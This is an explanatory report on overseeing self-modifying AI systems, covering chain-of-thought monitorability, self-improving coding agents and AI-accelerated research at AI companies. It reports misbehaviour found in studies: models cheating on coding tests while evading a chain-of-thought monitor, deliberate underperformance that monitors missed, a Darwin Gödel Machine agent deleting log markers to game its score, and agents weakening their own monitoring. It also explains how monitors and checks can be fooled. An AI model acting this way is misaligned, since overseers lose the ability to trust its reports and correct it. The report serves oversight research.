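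| Hidden code | The choice or order of words carries information that a reader can't see | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and see whether performance drops |

### Training that makes the text less informative

Developers train a model's chain of thought to help produce good answers, whereas a monitor uses it to predict what the model will do. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that training for good answers doesn't necessarily preserve information that is useful only for prediction. Their experiments show two ways this information can be lost.

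Pressure to be brief is one thing that can make a system's reasoning harder to read. Developers apply it because shorter reasoning is cheaper. Anwar and colleagues trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reach correct answers with less text. A second model then graded how much of the necessary reasoning the text contained and how easily a person could follow it, for a combined score from 0 to 4. On graduate-level science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. The decline was small, but it happened without anyone trying to make the reasoning harder to read.

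The other is pressure from the monitor itself. Anwar and colleagues trained a smaller model to pass visible programming tests while avoiding detection by a monitor that read its chain of thought. The model often cheated by writing code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of these cases.

An acceptance check meant to protect legibility might reject every successor whose reasoning looks suspicious. This favours successors that behave well, but also those that misbehave without writing anything suspicious, and over many rounds the check could select for the second kind. An overseer could keep one monitor out of the acceptance decision and use it only for occasional audits, though these may become less useful with repetition, as hidden tests can.

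*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds another possible cause, a reward that fails to capture what developers want. It also mentions cases where developers accidentally grade the chain of thought. Even grading only the final output can change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

Anwar and colleagues also tried to reverse the damage without using a monitor. They rewarded the model when its chain of thought made its output easier to predict. For a prompt x, the model writes several chains z₁, …, zₙ, each followed by an output. If output o followed chain z, the reward before an adjustment for length is

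log P(o | x, z) − log [average over k of P(o | x, zₖ)].

Suppose there are four chains, and an output has probability 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, and the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the output had probability 0.8 after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because reading the right chain would not help predict the output. A model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code, so Anwar and colleagues penalised the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain.

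This training restored 56% of the readability lost on the science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics it restored only 24% of the lost readability. For the model that had learned to evade its monitor, the share of cheating that the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, with few false alarms. So training can improve legibility as well as damage it, although the monitor still missed most of the repaired model's cheating.

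### What tests of current models show

The clearest recent decline is in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how often Astra and earlier models follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one test, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

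Astra can also do more than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models this way on competition mathematics and estimated that Astra could solve half of the problems that take about 31 minutes, compared with about 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. It also found Astra's written reasoning more compressed than that of earlier models, though still generally understandable.

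These abilities make evasion possible. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to attack a decoy storage system, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When they also told Astra that such a monitor was watching, it wrote much less in its chain of thought, and some successful attacks had no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

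Seeing the actions helps much less when the misbehaviour looks like an honest mistake. In another experiment, researchers told models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection. The chain-of-thought monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which had access to the full record, caught almost none of either model's deliberate errors.

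Astra doesn't seem able to hide long reasoning inside innocent text. OpenAI told it to write software while secretly solving maths problems that needed at least 1,000 tokens of output, and the monitor with full access always detected the maths. In tests where nobody encouraged evasion, Astra's reasoning was less revealing than its predecessor's, mainly because it was shorter. Most of the difference disappeared when researchers compared chains of equal length.

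OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) emphasises that most of the worrying results come from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. On about 54,000 simulated programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but the drop could reflect poorer detection as well as better behaviour, so the count alone is not enough to determine how much of the improvement is real. OpenAI concludes that developers need to audit models in ways that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

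Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than the company's past models. Once researchers allowed for length, however, it was no better at controlling its chain of thought than an earlier Gemini model. Anthropic reported a slight increase in this ability for Claude Mythos 5.1. The companies use different tests, so their figures don't show which model is easiest to read. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a standard based on whether a person could follow the text. An AI monitor may be able to follow text that a person can't, so this standard gives a cautious estimate of monitorability and could serve as an early warning.

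### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A model can keep its intermediate results as vectors instead of writing them as words. The vectors it passes between layers are lists of thousands of numbers, whereas a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. Researchers have built experimental models that feed such vectors back in as input, which lets them reason for many steps without producing text. This is called latent reasoning or, informally, "neuralese". It could be faster and more powerful than reasoning in words, but it would leave an overseer with no text to read.

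A looped transformer is a less drastic design that runs the same block of layers several times before it writes each token. For example, a block of 20 layers that runs four times gives the model 80 layers of calculation per token. The model still writes a chain of thought, but it can do more calculation before each token.

Two days before OpenAI released Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model and would make it reveal less of its thinking. Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, leaves open whether looping is related to hidden reasoning.

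Davies and Bearman say that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the looped design, and that nobody has confirmed latent reasoning in any leading model. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That control grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, and OpenAI is still investigating why. OpenAI's statement is only about control over the text, so it leaves open whether a design change helped Astra do more without writing out its reasoning.

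### Comparing the inside of two versions

If the text becomes less informative, an overseer can look at the network itself. A network consists of many small units called neurons, and the numbers they output on a given input are its activations. To find out what training changed, researchers can proceed as follows:

1. They run the old and new versions on the same text and record the activations.
2. They fit a single "dictionary" to both sets of recordings. It breaks the activations down into features, patterns that ideally stand for one thing each, such as legal language or doubt.
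3. They look for features that are much more active in one version than in the other.
4. They strengthen or suppress those features in the new version and see whether its behaviour changes.

The last step guards against features that look meaningful but have no effect. Dictionaries fitted to networks with random weights can also produce features that seem interpretable, so researchers need to check that a feature reflects something the network has learned.

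Refitting a dictionary after every change takes time, so an overseer would prefer to reuse the old tools. One such tool is a probe, a small program that reads some of the model's activations and estimates, for instance, whether the model is being deceptive. Suppose a probe raises an alarm whenever neuron 1 outputs a value above 2, and a successor swaps neurons 1 and 2 along with all their connections. The successor behaves exactly like the old version on every input, but the probe now reads the wrong neuron. The overseer has to re-test the probe as well, because testing the model's behaviour wouldn't reveal the swap.

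Ordinary further training starts from the existing weights and is unlikely to rearrange them this way. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues took dictionaries fitted to basic language models and tested them on the chat models trained from those models. The dictionaries worked well for two pairs of models but not for a third. Nothing would make a successor trained from scratch keep the old arrangement, so tools fitted to its predecessor would probably be useless.

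Researchers use dictionaries because a single neuron can respond to a mixture of unrelated things. But some neurons have one clear function, and an overseer could track one of these through a series of small updates without fitting a new dictionary each time. The neuron's function might still change along the way, and a successor with a new design would have different neurons. An overseer who knew what each neuron does would still have to learn how millions of them combine to produce a decision.

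Design also affects how readable the neurons are. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes changing the formula for a neuron's output without hurting performance. The change raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation from 35% to 60%. But it may have made some of the remaining features even harder to find, so a higher share of readable neurons doesn't necessarily mean that less is hidden.

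### Asking the system about itself

An overseer could also ask a successor what has changed. Zhang and colleagues review experiments on whether language models can describe their own states, and the results conflict. In an experiment by Binder and colleagues, one model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did, even though the second had been trained on examples of the first one's behaviour. This suggests that the first model had information about itself that the second lacked. But Song and colleagues tested 21 models on grammar and found that a model was no better at predicting its own judgements than those of a similar model.

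Other experiments suggest that any access models have to their own internal activity is partial. Li and colleagues found that models can monitor only a small part of it. In an experiment by Fonseca Rivera and Africa, models learned to detect when researchers had tampered with their activations, but the tampering still affected them.

The results most relevant to self-modification come from models that had just been trained further. Betley and colleagues found that such models could accurately describe tendencies they had acquired, such as a preference for risk, and could report triggers for hidden behaviour. Vaugrante and colleagues found that models with harmful tendencies rated themselves as more harmful, and that these ratings closely matched their actual behaviour. Such reports could help an overseer even if the models inferred them the way an outsider would. But a deceptive model could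 give false answers, so an overseer can't rely on self-reports alone.

Self-knowledge of this kind doesn't run into Löb's theorem. Zhang and colleagues place useful self-modelling between two extremes. One is a program that prints its own text, which has a complete copy of itself but no information about how it behaves. The other is a system that proves all its own proofs correct, which Löb's theorem rules out. Between them is a program that obtains its own code through Kleene's theorem, simulates it for T steps, evaluates the result and changes the code accordingly.

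Such a program determines what a particular run produced, and even a weak theory of arithmetic can prove facts of that kind. The program never has to assume that whatever it proves is true. But the simulation gives no information about step T + 1. If the program begins by simulating itself, the simulation doesn't even reach the program's own conclusion, because simulating T steps takes at least T steps, so the simulated copy is still running its own simulation when time runs out.

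A better self-model would help the system more directly than it would help people. Overseers would still have to interpret the self-model if it consists of activations, or decide whether to believe the system's description if it puts the self-model into words.

### Which limits are permanent

Rao's theorem is a logical limit, so it holds no matter how developers train a system. Any explanation with lower Kolmogorov complexity than the system will be wrong for some input.

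Rice's theorem also implies that, if a system's written reasoning counts as part of its output, no program can decide for every system whether the reasoning mentions every payment the system makes. As with the purchasing agent, an overseer can still ensure this for a particular system by adding a filter that blocks any payment the reasoning doesn't mention.

No such filter can ensure that the text gives the real reason for a payment. Two programs can produce the same text and the same payments on every input, while one uses the reasoning it writes and the other decides first and writes the text afterwards. Ordinary tests of behaviour therefore can't distinguish them. An overseer has to change the text and see whether the payment changes, or look inside the program, and both are possible in principle.

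Yampolskiy's point that some explanations are too complicated for anyone to understand rests on the limits of human memory and patience. Better tools may raise those limits, but no theorem guarantees that the tools will keep up with more capable systems.

The other failures result from how developers currently build and train models. Logic doesn't require a successor to write less, control its chain of thought more closely or reason in vectors. Experiments by Anwar and colleagues show that developers can partly reverse some of this damage. But OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra gained so much control over its chain of thought, so it can't be sure of preventing the same thing in Astra's successor.

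## Self-modifying agents in practice and how they are overseen

Researchers have built many agents that modify themselves, and nearly all rely on tests instead of proofs. Coding agents are the most common kind, because an agent that can write software can also rewrite the software it runs on. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) compares their results, mostly on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. An agent solves a task if its change to a project's code passes the project's tests.

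| System | What changes | Tasks solved before and after |
|---|---|---:|
| MemCoder | Its memory of earlier code changes | 68.4% → 77.8% |
| Live-SWE-agent | Its tools, while it is working | 70.6% → 75.4% |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Its own code | 17% → 53%* |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | 20% → 50%* |
| SSR | Its model's weights | up 10.4 points |

Results marked with an asterisk come from only part of the benchmark. The agents also start from different language models, so the table doesn't show which method works best. An agent that already solves 70% of the tasks has less room to improve.

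### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but dropped the requirement of a proof. They began with one simple agent, which consisted of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The agent could rewrite its own Python code but not the model's weights. Each of 80 rounds on SWE-bench went like this:

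1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The fixed program tests the new agent on ten tasks to see whether it can still edit code. An agent that passes gets 50 more tasks, and a top performer gets another 140.
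5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the program discards it.

An agent can pass this acceptance check and join the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. Its low score only makes the program less likely to pick it as a parent. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, so a check that accepted only improvements would have ended the lineage that produced it.

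The researchers also tried the system without an archive, always modifying the latest working version, and found that one bad change made later improvements harder. When they used the original agent to write every change, the system improved early on and then more slowly. So both the archive and the agent's growing skill at rewriting itself seem to have helped.

The useful changes were fairly ordinary. The agent learned to view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. These changes also helped models that were not used in the run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original code solved 19% of the tasks and the best evolved code solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 23% to 33%.

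The team ran a second experiment on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Part of that gap is probably luck. If 80 agents each try 50 tasks and have an even chance of solving each one, the highest score will typically be about 67%, although no agent is better than any other. An overseer who picks the best of many versions should therefore test it again on new tasks before believing its score.

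### What the archive lets researchers see

The archive contains each version's code changes, prompts and test results. Researchers can use it to draw a family tree of the agents, list every change that led to the best one, and go back to any earlier version. They found, for example, that many later improvements built on version 24. The archive makes the agents' development traceable, and the changes are fairly legible because they are ordinary code.

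The record was useful in a smaller experiment. Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to reduce a kind of hallucination in which the agent sometimes claimed to have used a tool, such as a test program, when it hadn't. The scoring function detected these false claims using special markers in the agent's logs. One version removed the markers, against its instructions, and got a high score without solving the problem. The score alone made this version look successful, but the researchers could find the deletion in the code changes.

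The agent didn't need to change the scoring function, because it could change what the function read. The payment filter described earlier is safer in this respect because it examines the payment orders themselves, so the agent can't send a forbidden order while giving the filter misleading evidence about it. For any check, an overseer therefore has to ask whether the system can alter either the check or the evidence that the check uses.

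In the main experiments, the agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access, and each run had a strict time limit. The agents couldn't edit these protections or the program that picked parents and kept the archive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents, but warn that repeated changes could amplify any flaw that the benchmark doesn't measure and make an agent's code harder to understand.

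### Judging a version by its descendants

The agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) also edits its own code. Its score rose from 17% to 53% on a random selection of SWE-bench tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe its method as hill-climbing, which means it keeps building on the best result so far, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine can return to a weaker version and try another route.

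The Darwin Gödel Machine still uses benchmark scores to decide which agents should have more offspring. This makes sense if an agent that is better at fixing other people's bugs is also better at improving itself. The later Huxley-Gödel Machine's designers found that being better at one often doesn't mean being better at the other. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), they therefore rate an agent by combining the scores of all its descendants.

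Suppose agent A solves 50% of the tasks, and its two offspring solve 42% and 45%. Agent B solves 40%, but its offspring solve 52% and 58%. A system that chooses the next parent by its descendants' performance would pick B, even though A scores higher itself. The designers proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent with access to the true value of this measure could imitate a Gödel machine. But the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the system has to estimate it from the ones it has already produced. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore describes the method as an approximation to the original ideal.

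If an agent's test score is a poor guide to how capable its descendants will be, there is little reason to expect a good safety score to carry over to them either. An overseer concerned with safety would have to test the descendants as well.

Designers have also begun to let agents modify parts of the process that used to be fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent can modify the procedure it uses to propose and apply changes. This may speed up improvement, but it leaves the overseer with fewer parts that can be relied on to stay the same. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest keeping one part of a system unmodifiable so that it can evaluate the rest and halt it if necessary. The rest of the system would have to be unable to tamper with the evidence this trusted kernel uses.

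### How much AI companies' models do

AI companies' current models help to build their replacements. People still share in the work, so in Yampolskiy's terms this is indirect self-modification.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output compared with having no AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

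Claude is strongest at research when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

In a more open-ended project, agents running on Claude studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

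People at Anthropic still decide which problems are worth working on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. The company tried to measure how close Claude is to taking over some of these decisions. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked models to suggest a next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for a model released five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude also judged these comparisons. They are better evidence that the models are improving than that their judgement matches a researcher's.

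### Whether AI has doubled the pace

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on computing, staffing and test results. METR's main conclusion, as summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

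The twofold estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 from Anthropic's combined benchmark index, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself.

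Even a twofold acceleration would mean that AI was increasing researchers' output by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the increase in three steps:

1. Models improve because of both more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3.
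2. Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress grows with the square root of labour, so going 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's final guess is about 10 times.

Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, and a different split in the first step or a different weight for labour in the second would change it considerably. If it is roughly right, it matters for oversight as well as speed, because a researcher who directs ten times as much work but reviews it no faster can give each piece only about a tenth of the attention.

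### Human approval and automatic review

Anthropic's engineers already produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. An automated reviewer based on Claude now reads each proposed change before it can enter the codebase. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

That is a benefit, but it also means that Claude reviews code that Claude mostly wrote, and it may tend to overlook the same types of mistakes it tends to make. If Claude also helps maintain the review software, it could in principle change how its own code is reviewed. The company could prevent this by requiring people to write and approve every change to that software, much as the purchasing agent's overseer kept the installer and proof checker fixed.

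Human reviewers are harder for an agent to tamper with than automated checks, but it can still influence what they see. It may write the code, the summary of the code and the tests meant to show that the code works. Reviewers who rely on the summary have much the same weakness as the scoring function that relied on the agent's markers. The study of open-source reviewers found that they also tend to approve more of agents' changes as they get used to them.

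Monitoring software has the same weakness if the agents it watches can access it. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. In a separate three-week exercise at the company, METR and the research group Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this.

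### Thresholds in company policies

AI companies can also decide in advance what level of automated research would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic does this in its Responsible Scaling Policy. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, it has a threshold for dramatic acceleration with two conditions:

- the company observes or expects progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research;
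- the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to growth in computing power or other inputs.

Since METR's estimates fall on both sides of two, whoever decides whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold has a lot of discretion. Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how much the wording can matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

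In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But it thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have also become less definite. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic released a substantially revised policy in February 2026. Semafor reports that the company replaced the automatic trigger with more flexible responses, partly because executives saw little sense in stopping alone while competitors raced ahead. That worry is understandable, but the change leaves the company free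 to decide what to do when it has the most to lose by stopping.

A model can't rewrite the policy, although the company can, but it may still be able to influence the measurements. A model that deliberately did badly on the benchmarks would make progress look slower, and the tests on GPT-6 Astra showed that monitors can miss deliberate errors. A more ordinary problem is that scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are approaching their maximum. Once models solve nearly every task, scores can't rise much further, so the index could miss an acceleration even if no model underperforms deliberately.

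### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can check a company's account of its own models, but they depend on the company for access. The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

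This is better than silent redaction because readers know where the gaps are, but they still can't check the reasoning. Cotra points out that METR's grounds for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are among the redacted parts, so the public has to trust METR's judgement on that question.

METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions might affect METR's future access. It also disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

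METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite these pressures. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claims about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and questions that were too coarse.

The model under assessment had no control over what METR published, but it may have been used for a small part of the work. Anthropic gave METR free access to its AI service, which METR used mainly to analyse data. Nobody has suggested that Claude distorted the results. Still, when evaluators use a model to help study that same model, it could affect their conclusions. They could guard against this by repeating the most important calculations with ordinary statistical software or another company's model.

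Redactions are harder for evaluators to deal with, because only the company can choose to lift them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report from Anthropic. Legislators would then see the redacted evidence without the company's permission. But they would still rely on records that Anthropic collected, increasingly with software that Claude wrote.
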